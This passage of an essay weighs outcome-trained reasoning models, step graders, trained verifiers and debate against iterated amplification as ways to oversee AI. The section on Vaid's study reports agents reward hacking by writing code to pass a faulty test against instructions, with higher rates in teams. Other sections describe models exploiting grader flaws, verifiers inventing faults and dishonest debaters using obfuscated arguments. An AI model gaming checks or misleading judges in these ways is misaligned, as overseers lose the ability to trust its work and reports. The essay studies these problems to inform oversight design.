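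4. Training made answers with a positive *A*ᵢ more likely and answers with a negative one less likely, while limiting how far the model could change at once.

Suppose every answer has the right format and 4 of the 16 are correct. The average reward for correctness is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer gets 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If only one answer is correct, it gets 3.87, so rare successes on hard questions have a strong effect. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from the comparison. The reward applies to the whole answer, so nobody has to identify which steps were responsible.

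R1-Zero trained for 10,400 rounds, each with 32 questions and about 16 answers per question, for a total of about 5.3 million answers. Its score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and to 86.7% when it took the most common of several answers. DeepSeek-V3, which had the same starting point but conventional further training, scored 39.2%.

R1-Zero's answers grew longer during training, and the model began to check its work, go back and try other approaches. At one point its use of the word "wait" suddenly increased. It learned to do by itself much of what Tree of Thoughts did with an outside program. DeepSeek's training questions included the Game of 24.

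DeepSeek had skipped the usual stage of imitating examples because it suspected that "human-defined reasoning patterns may limit model exploration". People's written solutions often leave out the checking and second thoughts that a model needs to learn. The paper also argues that a model trained to copy human thinking cannot do better than its examples. This is very close to Sutton's view, and to the version of premise 3 that puts an upper limit on amplification. R1 also did worse when its prompt contained worked examples, the kind of help that least-to-most prompting relied on.

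The comparison with DeepSeek-V3 does not isolate the effect of human reasoning patterns, because the two models' training differed in many ways. Before reinforcement learning began, R1-Zero had been trained on a great deal of human-written mathematics and code, and some web pages in its data contained answers generated by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek's early attempts at outcome training with smaller models produced no meaningful gains on the AIME. Outcome training worked once a model had learned enough from text to produce some correct answers.

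### Why DeepSeek dropped step graders and tree search

DeepSeek tried both of the main hand-structured alternatives and reported three problems with step graders. Steps are hard to define in general reasoning. Whether a step is correct is also hard to judge, since automatic labels may be poor and human labels do not scale. Once a model trains on a grader's scores, it learns to exploit the grader's mistakes, so developers have to keep retraining the grader. DeepSeek agreed that step graders were good at choosing among finished answers, which is what Lightman and colleagues had used them for, but found their advantage in training too small to justify the extra computation.

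DeepSeek tried tree search by having the model divide its answers into marked steps and using a second model to estimate which partial answers were promising. This copied AlphaGo's approach, but text offers far more choices than chess or Go. DeepSeek therefore limited how far the search could expand from each point, which could leave the model stuck on mediocre solutions. The second model was also hard to train well, and without good estimates the main model could not keep improving through its own search.

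These reasons are plausible, but *DeepSeek-R1* gives no scores for either attempt and warns that its failures do not prove the methods cannot work. Researchers have kept trying to combine feedback on steps with feedback on outcomes. *VeriGate* (2026) also warns that models exploit step graders, but it puts step-level supervision back into group-relative training, controlled by a verifier.

Tree search returned within months in *DeepSearch* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), which started with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had almost stopped improving after 3,000 steps of outcome training. The program builds a tree of partial solutions, checks the answers at the ends of the branches, and passes the results back to earlier steps, so each step gets its own score without human labels. It then continues from whichever unfinished step in the tree looks most promising. If every answer is wrong,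 the model learns from the wrong solution in which it was most confident.

DeepSearch raised the average score on six mathematics tests from 61.70% to 62.95% using 330 GPU hours. Ordinary training reached 62.02% after 1,883 GPU hours. The first version of the search lowered the score to 60.27%, and the method overtook ordinary training only after several changes to how it scored steps and chose where to search next. The improvement is small, and it may be overstated because the researchers measured these changes on the same six tests.

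If the result holds for larger models, DeepSeek gave up on tree search too early. But it would give little support to human-structured decomposition. People supplied the rules for exploring the tree, but not the subquestions. The search creates its own possible steps and learns their value from checked answers, which is the kind of method Sutton recommends.

### Can outcomes replace marks for each step?

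Process supervision gives more information than outcome supervision, which is one reason to expect it to work better. A single mark at the end of a 20-step solution doesn't show where it went wrong, as a mark for each step would. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) studied in theory how much a learner loses without the step marks. They assumed that the quality of a solution is the sum of the qualities of its steps, and that the learner has many past solutions with only their totals. The learner can then look for step scores that add up to the right totals, because the same kinds of steps appear in many different solutions.

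For any new way of solving problems, the error in its estimated quality is at most proportional to

*H*^(3/2) · √(*C* · log(*N*/*δ*) / *D*)

*H* is the number of steps, *D* is the number of past solutions, *N* is the number of scoring rules the learner considers, and *δ* is the chance that the guarantee fails. *C* measures how much more often the new method reaches some situation than the past solutions did. With everything else fixed, doubling the number of steps requires about eight times as many examples, which is a significant increase but not exponential growth. Jia and colleagues concluded that if process supervision does better in practice, the likely reason is a weakness in the algorithms that learn from outcomes.

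The guarantee depends on *C* being reasonably small, so the past solutions must already cover the situations that matter. A model that has to find its own examples may be much worse off. A follow-up paper, *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Fan Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025), gives an efficient method for many such problems, but also constructs a two-step problem where learning from outcomes alone is impractical. The rewards in this problem depend on *d* unknown numbers. A learner rewarded after each step needs a number of attempts that grows roughly with *d*², while one that sees only the total reward needs a number that grows exponentially with *d*. For *d* = 50, ignoring constants, that means 2,500 attempts versus about 5 × 10²¹. Nobody knows whether ordinary reasoning tasks contain many problems like this.

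Both papers also assume that step grades and outcome grades measure the same thing. If people object to a step for a reason that never affects the outcome, outcomes can't reveal that objection, however many there are. For example, a transit plan could reach a good total cost by a method its planners would reject. In Uesato and colleagues' experiments, the best model trained directly on final answers had a wrong step in 12.4% of its solutions with correct final answers, compared with 3.8% for the best model trained with a step grader.

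When bad steps lead to bad outcomes, models can learn to recognise those steps from outcomes alone. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rewards a model only for correctly predicting whether a solution reaches the right answer. To predict well, the model has to examine the solution's steps as it thinks, and it becomes better at finding mistakes in them. This extends what Uesato and colleagues noticed in their outcome grader and reduces the need for human labels. The method cannot replace human judgement about steps on tasks where nobody can check the outcome.

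### New ability or better use of old ability?

R1-Zero may have improved because it learned to solve problems its starting model could not, or because it learned to find more reliably the solutions that model could already produce. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to distinguish these possibilities with a measure called pass@*k*. A model gets *k* attempts at each problem and passes if at least one is correct. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of being correct, the model has a 92% chance of passing with 256 attempts.

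Yue and colleagues compared models before and after training on verifiable rewards in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of mathematics problems, an original model with 32 billion parameters was about 9% ahead after 128 attempts. The researchers checked some of the reasoning by hand to rule out lucky guesses, and usually found at least one valid solution. They concluded that training makes good solutions more likely but adds no fundamentally new ones, and that it can leave a model unable to solve some problems it could solve before.

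If this is right, outcome training depends on human knowledge more than its success suggests, because the useful ways of reasoning were already in the original model, which had learned them mostly from people's writing. This fits Rogers's argument that language models still depend on human knowledge. It also fits how the group-relative method works, since there is nothing to reward if all 16 attempts fail.

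But pass@*k* gives the original model credit for one correct answer even if the other 127 are wrong. Someone has to find the correct one, and without an automatic check, that may be as hard as solving the problem. A model that gets the answer at the first attempt is far more useful, whether or not the difference counts as a new ability. The models in the study were also fairly small, and its conclusion covers the training methods of the time. Yue and colleagues suggested that larger-scale training and longer interaction with an environment might produce new abilities. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training can produce them when it follows a curriculum, a planned order of problems.

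Yue and colleagues found that distillation, unlike reinforcement learning, enabled a model to solve problems it could not solve before. The distilled model learned from a stronger model's solutions. DeepSeek also found an advantage for distillation. A 32-billion-parameter model scored 47.0% on AIME 2024 after more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, while the same starting model scored 72.6% after imitating solutions from R1. Amplification also trains a model to imitate a stronger system, so these results support that half of the method. In DeepSeek's case, however, the stronger system's ability came from outcome training, not from subquestions chosen by a person.

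### Back to human examples

R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese, its reasoning was hard to read, and it was poor at general writing, so DeepSeek did not offer it as its finished product. To build R1, DeepSeek went back to the original language model and trained it to imitate thousands of examples whose reasoning came from R1-Zero. People had first rewritten some of that reasoning in a natural, conversational style, another model had rewritten more of it similarly, and people had checked the results. DeepSeek then alternated between reinforcement learning and training on further examples, and added a reward for keeping to one language.

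| Model | AIME 2024 | Chinese olympiad, 2024 | General requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 88.1 | 24.7 |
| After the rewritten examples | 59.0 | 58.0 | 50.1 |
| After reinforcement learning | 74.0 | 73.9 | 55.8 |
| After a broader set of examples | 78.1 | 77.3 | 62.1 |
| Final R1 | 79.8 | 78.8 | 87.6 |

The last column gives the percentage of cases in which a judge preferred the model's answer on AlpacaEval, a test of everyday instructions. Training on the rewritten examples produced a model that was far better than R1-Zero at following such instructions but far worse at mathematics. DeepSeek attributed the weaker mathematics to the small number of examples. Further training raised the AIME score slightly above R1-Zero's, but the score on the Chinese olympiad remained almost ten points lower. These results partly support the idea that human patterns hinder models, although DeepSeek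 changed several things at each stage.

Human examples were most useful where no program could check the answer. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of its training questions because they were too hard to check. For tasks like writing, it relied on human-annotated examples and used only a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning with a model of people's preferences. With more steps, R1 started to exploit that model's mistakes. DeepSeek describes tasks without a reliable reward as an open problem for outcome training.

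### The record by late 2026

AI has since had major successes with proofs. If a proof is written in a language such as Lean, a program can check it line by line. In November 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, a central open problem in optimisation. Sophie Huiberts (November 2026) reports in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that it passed this check. In December, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, and the main result has a proof in Lean, according to GeekRadar (December 2026) in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere*. The set of tasks with checkable outcomes can therefore grow. DeepSeek excluded proofs in 2025, and within two years programs were checking AI proofs of results that mathematicians had failed to reach.

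Progress has also been fast on work that people have to judge. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid for, and measures how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025) found that the best agent managed this on 2.5% of projects. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

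These results show that current methods can get past school mathematics and can work where no program can mark the answer. They are much weaker evidence about which methods produced the results, because the companies have not disclosed how they trained these models. The training could include outcome rewards, human examples, step-level feedback and learned decomposition in any proportion.

### What this means for amplification

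Reasoning models are another good case for premise 1. The stages in least-to-most prompting and Tree of Thoughts were for reasoning itself, which makes them closer to amplification than the stages in early speech and vision systems. These methods were ahead for about two years. Once developers could train a model on millions of checked answers, it learned to divide, check and revise its work without being given a scheme. For mathematics and programming, it would now be surprising if a person's choice of subquestions made a better training target than the correct answer.

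But none of these comparisons included amplification. A prompt template involves no training, so it cannot improve from one round to the next. A step grader scores one model's solution, and does not give that model helpers or combine their answers. DeepSeek's complaint that models exploit a learned grader applies to versions of amplification that turn the combined system's judgements into a reward, but less directly to the basic version, where the model imitates the combined answer.

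R1-Zero's training method would not work directly for the choice between two transit designs, because nobody could quickly score 16 answers to that question. Developers would have to rely on skill carried over from tasks like mathematics. R1-Zero gives some idea of how much carries over, because its reinforcement learning used only questions with checkable answers. It scored 75.8% on graduate-level science, compared with 71.5% for the final R1, but on everyday requests a judge preferred its answers only 24.7% of the time. Mixed languages and poor presentation explain some of that low rate, and they are easier to fix than bad judgement about what a city needs.

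## The reply that the lesson is about capability, not oversight

Premise 3 predicts that iterated amplification will fall behind training on outcomes, but a developer can train on outcomes only if there are some to measure. Defenders of amplification can argue that Sutton's evidence concerns how a system reaches a goal, while amplification is a way to specify one. The reply has three premises and a conclusion:

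1. In each of Sutton's cases, researchers could measure success without a theory of how to do the task.
2. The bitter lesson is a claim about which methods best reach a goal once such a measure exists. It gives no guidance on how to specify the goal.
3. Iterated amplification is for tasks that have no such measure. The human's subquestions and ways of combining answers supply an oversight signal, the judgement or reward that tells a model in training what counts as good work.

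**Conclusion:** the bitter lesson gives no reason to expect amplification to lose on those tasks.

Amplification might still fail on them for other reasons, but the history of chess and speech recognition cannot show that it will.

### Goals and methods

The designers of a chess program have to specify that checkmate wins. No amount of computation could replace this human knowledge, because a program that discovered some other rule would be playing a different game. Sutton does not object to knowledge of this kind. In his interview with Patel, he called the reward function "arbitrary" and gave the examples of winning at chess and, for a squirrel, getting nuts. He also said that without a goal there is no right or wrong, or better or worse. On his view, search and learning need to be supplied with a goal before they can start.

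People helped measure success in speech and vision, which complicates premise 1. A transcript is correct if it matches what a careful listener would write, and an image label if it matches what people would call the object. But a person can recognise a cat without knowing how they do it. Their label specifies the program's goal and leaves the method open, whereas a rule like "find the edges first" prescribes a method.

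Amplification fits this distinction less neatly. Nobody can label a transit design good or bad at a glance, the way they could label a picture of a cat, so the person demonstrates a procedure for reaching a judgement. Premise 3 is right that the procedure's purpose is to specify a goal, but critics can point out that it takes the form of a theory of how to think about transit.

### Two developers with equal computation

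Suppose two developers have the same amount of computing power. One trains a model to prove theorems and has a program that checks each proof. The other trains a model to plan a transit system, whose results will come in ten years. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, proposes that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how easy its solutions are to verify. He lists five properties that matter, and the two tasks differ on most of them:

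| Property | Proving theorems | Planning a transit system |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone agrees on what a good solution is | Yes, once someone has stated the theorem formally | Only partly, since residents want different things |
| Checking takes seconds | Usually | No, it takes about ten years |
| Developers can check many solutions at once | Yes | No, since a city builds only one system |
| The check closely tracks quality | Yes, for correctness | Weakly, since the city also changes for other reasons |
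| Solutions are easy to rank | Not very, since a proof simply passes or fails | No |

If checking a proof takes one second, one processor can check more than 300 million in ten years, and ten processors can check ten times as many. But the transit developer gets one result from each city that builds a system, and extra computation cannot make those results arrive sooner. The developer also never learns how the rejected design would have done.

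In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) give an example that resembles the first developer's position. DeepMind's AlphaProof started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated 100 million more by working with a proof system. But Sutton told Patel that mathematics is a special case because it mostly involves working out the consequences of assumptions, whereas a system has to learn how the physical world behaves.

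For the second developer, "training on outcomes" could mean waiting for the results, using a proxy or asking people for their approval.

Patel asked Sutton about a task with a similar wait, founding a company that might pay off only after ten years. Sutton's answer was temporal difference learning, in which a system learns to predict its long-term success and treats each improvement in that prediction as a reward. Suppose a model puts the chance that a transit plan will meet the city's goals at 40%, and a geological survey raises this to 55%. The increase rewards the decision to order the survey, years before any train runs. But the model must first learn to make good predictions. Temporal difference learning can pass final results back to earlier decisions, but it needs those results to learn from. A chess program can finish millions of games and correct its estimates after each one. The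 transit developer has only the records of the few systems already built, in cities whose differences also affected the results.

A simulation of the city would be a much faster proxy. It could score any number of designs, so the developer could use all the computation they had. But transport engineers would have to build the simulator from their own assumptions about how people travel. The measure would then contain the human knowledge that outcome training was supposed to avoid, and a model trained hard on the simulator would find designs that score well because of the simulator's mistakes.

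The last option is to have planners rate complete designs before anyone builds them. Silver and Sutton call this "human prejudgement" and argue that it limits performance, because a system cannot discover strategies that its raters fail to appreciate. The system may also learn to make its work look good to the raters. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) notes that models trained for open-ended writing without a reliable check tend to produce fluent text of low quality, and a transit plan could likewise read well but be poor. Amplification also relies on prejudgement, but it gives the planner many helpers to examine the design.

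Combining these options can reduce the harm from any one of them. Ought described a business adviser that would imitate decisions people think look good in advance, and use predictions of long-term results only to choose between decisions that look about equally good. If a transit developer did the same, an error in the simulator could affect only the choice among designs that planners already found acceptable.

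In each case, a developer who avoids amplification trains on a substitute for the outcome, which none of the researchers in Sutton's examples had to do.

### When models game the measure

An imperfect measure can still be useful. Suppose a developer generates 100 transit designs and picks the one with the highest score. With a perfect measure, the chosen design would typically be about 2.5 standard deviations better than average. If the score also contains random errors as large as the real differences between designs, the chosen design would typically still be about 1.8 standard deviations better. The larger danger is that a model learns to produce designs that score higher than they should, because its score can then keep rising while its designs get no better.

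Even an honest model can satisfy a measure without doing what people want. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested AI agents on 18 real tasks from two large open-source software projects. The agents often wrote working code that nobody could use as it stood, because of inadequate tests, poor formatting or low general quality. METR concluded that automatic scoring may overestimate how useful such agents are.

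In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied what agents do when the measure is wrong. Reward hacking means getting a good score by exploiting flaws in the grading. Vaid gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code would fail. They could submit correct code anyway or report the fault, but the instructions forbade them to write code just to pass the faulty test. Agents using one of OpenAI's models broke this rule in 7% of cases when they worked alone.

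The cheating rate rose to 33% in teams, even in the first round, when agents had no teammates' work to see. Vaid traced the increase to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Single agents that read this sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents without it cheated in 4 of 68. After seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% of agents cheated, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work.

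Better checking did not fully solve the problem. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents still cheated after seeing a teammate's attempt, nearly always a rejected one. Models also differed a great deal, and Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

Vaid used finished models and planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the results show how models respond to a bad measure, not what they would learn from training on one. The results still support premise 3 of the reply, because they suggest that telling a model which result counts can make it neglect what people asked for. They are also a warning for amplification, because once a person accepts a misleading answer, later versions of the model will learn to repeat it.

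### Rewards from real consequences

Silver and Sutton propose supplying goals without decomposition, through "grounded" rewards based on what happens after a system acts. Human feedback on a cake recipe, for example, is grounded if someone eats the cake and says whether it was tasty, but not if an expert judges the recipe by reading it.

Silver and Sutton suggest letting people steer such a system through a reward function that adapts to the user. If a user asks to get fitter, a neural network might base the reward on heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The system learns to increase that reward, while the user's reports of satisfaction gradually change how the network selects and combines the measurements. Silver and Sutton hope a small amount of human feedback could guide a large amount of independent learning.

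Training a network on a reward is a serious alternative to amplification for running a transit system. The reward could combine journey times, breakdowns, costs and passenger numbers. If residents complained that they could no longer get home at night, the network could learn to give late journeys more weight, even if nobody had thought of a subquestion about night buses beforehand.

The approach helps much less in choosing between two designs, because neither system exists yet to be measured. Silver and Sutton accept that learning from physical experience can't go faster than events in the world, giving drug trials as an example. They suggest that this limit might usefully slow down AI systems that improve themselves, but the transit developer would have to wait ten years.

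Grounded rewards can also leave things out. A reward based on journey times and costs does not reflect the risk of flooding until a flood happens. Silver and Sutton argue that people can often correct a bad reward by trial and error before the harm becomes serious. Trial and error can fix a timetable, but not a tunnel built in the wrong place. A system that aims to satisfy its users could also succeed by influencing what they report, a problem Christiano and colleagues raised about satisfaction ratings. Silver and Sutton say that their approach does not guarantee alignment, and that systems that act independently for long periods give people fewer chances to intervene.

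They also have a deeper objection to training on human judgement. A system trained on human thought from 300 years ago might have approached a physics problem in Newtonian terms, and without contact with the world it could not have discovered where those terms failed. The same could be true of HCH if the people in the tree only reasoned with one another. But amplification does not have to exclude evidence. A person in the tree can ask for a geological survey or the costs of comparable projects, and the answers can contradict what everyone in the tree believed. The objection is more convincing when applied to the choice of questions, since people with a mistaken picture of the world may not think to ask for the evidence that would correct it.

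### Whether skill carries over

The transit developer could also train a model on mathematics and programming, where software can check the results, and hope it becomes a better planner too. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 models that had been trained to reason. Most of the models that did well at mathematics did not carry their gains over to other subjects, and the training method was the best predictor of which ones did.

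Huan and colleagues then trained copies of one model on the same mathematics problems. One copy learned by reinforcement learning, with rewards for correct answers, and two others learned by imitating a stronger model's solutions. On four tests that need little reasoning, such as following instructions and answering questions in a conversation, the starting model averaged 45.7%. Reinforcement learning raised this to 53.2%, while imitation lowered it to 21.1% in one copy and 29.0% in the other.

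This result raises doubts about amplification, which in its basic form also trains by imitation. But amplification would use a broad range of questions, not just mathematics, and the model would imitate a system built from copies of itself. The experiment also provides limited evidence about tasks whose answers can't be checked, because the researchers scored every test by accuracy, even those outside mathematics.

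In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a small model on 5,000 prompts each. They rewarded some copies for answers that matched a reference, and others using a model that had learned to predict which responses people prefer. Their tests included some without correct answers, in which a judge model compared responses to everyday requests.

| Training | Mathematics (MATH500) | Everyday requests (AlpacaEval 2) | Everyday requests (Arena-Hard) |
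|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Checked answers in mathematics | 79.8 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Checked answers in many subjects | 77.6 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Predicted human preferences on conversations | 79.2 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Training on mathematics alone greatly improved the responses to everyday requests, so a good deal of skill carried over. But the model trained on predicted preferences did far better. Another model, trained on 46 times as many checked questions from many subjects, scored only 30.3 and 65.0, so more checked questions did not seem to close the gap. Yin and colleagues concluded that automatic checks do not reward the qualities that matter in open-ended conversation. This supports the reply, since it suggests that the models trained on checked answers lacked a suitable goal more than skill.

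It does not show that developers need decomposition to supply that goal. People can judge a short response by reading it, so ordinary human preferences were enough here. Preferences were nearly as good as checked answers for training models in mathematics, except on the hardest competition problems, where preferences led to a score of 11.7% and checked answers to 14.3%. Another model judged the everyday responses, so the scores for those responses measure a kind of approval, and a transit plan could win approval and still turn out badly.

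Evidence from larger models suggests that judgement carries over less well than technical skill. Redwood Research's 2026 post *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that AI agents could complete half of the software engineering tasks that would take a person somewhere between a month and several years, if the results were easy to check and the work needed few new ideas. These tasks were about 20 times longer than those the agents could manage on METR's standard tests; the author had expected them to be only four times longer. The post also describes the agents' "taste" and "judgment" as quite bad in many areas, slower to improve, and not very transferable between areas.

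In a post, Redwood Research gives two reasons why easy checking helps so much. Developers can use the checks in training, and the agent can use them while it works, testing each attempt and fixing what fails. Redwood suggests that the second matters more. If so, a planning model might gain a lot of skill from mathematics and programming and still do much worse on transit planning, because it could not build a transit system, see what broke and try again.

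A commenter on *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* offered another explanation, which is that these software tasks are easy to divide and delegate. The commenter expected weaker results on work that would be hard to hand to "a giant team of low-context humans". HCH is more or less such a team. If the commenter is right, amplification would also suit some of the tasks on which outcome-trained models look most impressive, and both approaches might fail on tasks that are hard to divide.

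Progress on hard-to-check work may also be faster than it looks. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* describes a test in which 12 models, released over three years, tried to reproduce an AI safety experiment. Almost every attempt by models before GPT-5 failed, so the ability seemed to appear suddenly. But scoring the attempts against a list of 14 requirements showed steady improvement from GPT-3.5 onward. The post argues that a task can look impossible to check because current models are too far from solving it. The transit developer cannot rely on this, because the list came from someone who already had the finished experiment to compare with.

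A comment on *9 kinds of hard-to-verify tasks* distinguishes tasks that are hard to check only because checking takes a lot of resources from tasks that are hard to check for other reasons, and predicts that AI will automate the first kind much sooner. Much of transit planning, such as forecasting costs and passenger numbers, is of the first kind. If skill carries over from mathematics, premise 3 of the original argument could therefore be true for the forecasts, but the value judgements would still lack an oversight signal.

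### Separating the skill from the goal

If amplification taught a model only goals, the distinction between goals and methods would fully exempt it from the bitter lesson. But Christiano and colleagues also want the model to learn the skill, and their subquestions for the transit example include factual ones about average speeds, waiting times, the frequency of delays and interest rates on debt. If a model trained on measured delays would forecast delays better than one trained by amplification, the bitter lesson fully applies to that part of amplification.

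Developers could train a model on outcomes wherever outcomes exist, and use decomposition only to grade what it produces. The model would propose a complete transit design by whatever method it had learned. A person with many helpers would then examine the design through subquestions and score it, and the developers would train the model to earn higher scores. This is close to the version of amplification that derives a reward from the combined system's judgements. Sutton's argument would no longer apply to how the model finds designs, because nobody would have told it how to look for them.

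But the grader may be unable to follow the work. Suppose the model proposes moving the main interchange away from the city centre, based on a pattern it has learned from travel records in thousands of cities. The planner asks about cost, capacity and journey times, and the design looks slightly worse than its rival on each. If the planner rejects it, the model learns to propose designs that planners already understand, and its extra skill goes unused. If the planner accepts it because the model has usually been right before, the planner is no longer checking the work. The planner could ask the helpers to explain the pattern, but only helpers about as capable as the model would understand it, and the planner would then need a reason to trust them.

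## Whether the lesson also applies to methods of oversight

Grading a transit design is itself a task. A planner who grades one by asking about cost, capacity and journey times is relying on a theory of how to grade, and Sutton expects methods built on such theories to fall behind. So even if amplification only specifies a goal, a critic can apply the original argument to grading and predict that graders with a structure chosen by people will do worse than graders that learned to grade. A model could learn to grade from work that experts have marked, or from tasks with known answers, and then grade work that nobody has checked.

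### Graders that follow a set procedure

Ought tested a structured grader with people in all the roles. In factored evaluation, a judge who cannot assess two answers directly asks smaller questions to choose between them. Ought's founder, Andreas Stuhlmüller, gave the example of a British wartime plan to build an aircraft carrier from ice and wood pulp. Two people read an article about the plan. One tries to answer honestly whether it could have worked, and the other tries to trick a judge who has not read the article. The judge asks for the best argument for one answer, then asks whether a claim in that argument is true, and continues until there is only an easy choice between two quotations.

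Ought (2020) reported results for 49 claims about film reviews. Experts read a review, wrote a claim that was clearly true or clearly false, and supported it with subclaims and quotations. Other experts added quotations against it. Each judge saw only one step, and the system accepted a claim only if the judges thought every step was likely to be valid. Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance. With the full argument, the system accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and 1 of the 25 false ones, an accuracy of 69%. But Ought chose the cut-offs after seeing the results, and two other settings gave 59% and 55%.

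Requiring every step to pass also makes long arguments more likely to be rejected, even when they are sound. If judges approve each valid step 90% of the time, independently of the other steps, an argument with four valid steps passes 66% of the time and one with 20 passes 12% of the time.

With a simpler cut-off, the system accepted nine false claims, and in eight of them the judges had overlooked missing evidence. Rebuttals had to be quotations, so critics could not use them to point out what the text left out. This is another case of the flooding problem, although Ought thought that letting critics make their own claims would help.

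Written scoring criteria, or rubrics, are a more common structured method. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,147 pairs of responses to requests. For each request, experts wrote a short list of yes-or-no criteria for a good response, without seeing the responses. A request for a walking tour for elderly people, for example, implies rest breaks and accessible routes. Models judging which response was better were about 27 percentage points more accurate with the experts' criteria than with criteria they wrote themselves. Extra computation during judging kept helping models that used the experts' criteria, but soon stopped helping those that wrote their own.

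The human contribution became more useful as computation increased, which is the opposite of what the bitter lesson predicts. But people also decided which response in each pair was better, so human criteria may have matched the answers partly because annotators think alike. The researchers also selected pairs likely to mislead a careless grader, such as those where the worse response was longer or better formatted. The gap may not last either, since *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) describes a method intended to close it.

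### Graders that learn to find faults

*Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (2025) classifies trained graders by whether they output only a score or write a critique first. Graders that write critiques have done well with little human input. *J1* (2025) describes a model that learned by reinforcement learning to reason before choosing between two responses. It trained only on artificially generated pairs and outperformed a grader trained on much more data.

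Critiques written by models have also helped human graders find flaws in summaries and code, though the models sometimes invent problems, according to the earlier work reviewed in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026). Larger models write better critiques, but their own work is also harder to critique.

The most developed trained grader in mathematics comes from DeepSeek. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, wanted to train a model to write proofs in ordinary mathematical language, which a proof checker such as Lean cannot read. They built the grader in stages:

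1. Experts scored a sample of model-written proofs as 1 (complete), 0.5 (minor errors) or 0 (fundamentally flawed), following written criteria.
2. A verifier learned to list a proof's faults and then score it. Its reward was 1 − |*s*′ − *s*|, where *s*′ is its own score and *s* is the expert's.
3. This reward had a loophole, because the verifier could give a bad proof the right score while inventing its faults. Experts therefore marked the verifier's critiques, and a second model, the meta-verifier, learned to judge whether the faults were real and justified the score.
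4. The verifier trained again, with its reward multiplied by the meta-verifier's mark.

The average mark for the verifier's critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores remained as accurate as before. An increase was to be expected, because the meta-verifier gave those marks and the verifier had been trained to get high marks from it.

The verifier's scores then became the reward for a model that writes proofs. As that model improved, its mistakes became harder to find, and the verifier needed new examples. The system produced these by running the verifier many times on each proof and having the meta-verifier check every reported fault. If enough critiques with confirmed faults agreed on the lowest score, the proof received that score. If the meta-verifier confirmed no faults, the proof received a 1. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human markers entirely, and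 its labels agreed well with experts' judgements in spot checks.

Experts also marked the finished model's best proofs. The model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. A trained grader can therefore greatly improve a model on work that no program can check. This is strong evidence that the bitter lesson applies to grading, because human effort per proof fell to zero while the grader kept improving.

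People still designed part of the grader. They wrote the criteria for a complete proof and split grading into two tasks, finding faults and checking whether those faults were real. Shao and colleagues added the second task to stop the verifier from reporting faults that didn't exist. It later helped them automate the marking, because confirming a fault is easier than finding one. The verifier learned to find faults, but the researchers still decided what counted as a fault and how the graders checked one another.

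### Debate

Debate also keeps a fixed procedure and leaves the content to the models. Geoffrey Irving proposed it in 2018 with Christiano and Amodei, who had also worked on amplification. Two models argue about an answer, and a person or a weaker model decides which one is right. People set the roles and the order of turns, but the debaters choose which subquestion to contest. A planner who forgot about flooding could still hear about it, because the model arguing against a design could win by raising it.

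Debate can also save the judge a great deal of work. Where a full tree of subquestions has 15,625 at its lowest level, a debate follows one path through the tree, so the judge may have to answer only one of those subquestions. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, proved that if a circuit of *s* logic gates can answer a question, the judge needs to read at most log(*s*) + 3 bits of the debate, or about 23 bits for a million gates. The result assumes ideal debaters, and real ones may not find the best point to contest.

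A dishonest debater can exploit that limitation with an obfuscated argument, which divides a false claim into parts so that nobody can tell which part is wrong. Suppose the debater claims that a very large number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. The debater offers two subclaims: the number has no factor between 2 and some number *X*, and it has none between *X* and its square root. The honest debater can run a test showing that the number is not prime, so one subclaim must be false, but cannot tell which. Anyone who could always tell could factor the number by repeating the question with ever smaller ranges, and no practical method can factor numbers of this size. Amplification has a similar weakness, since a person may divide a question into parts that no copy of the model can answer.

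Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed the rules so that the honest debater does not have to find the mistake:

1. The prover divides its claim into subclaims.
2. The estimator gives each subclaim a probability of being true.
3. The prover picks a subclaim and says whether its probability is too high or too low.
4. They repeat the process on that subclaim until they reach a question a person can judge.

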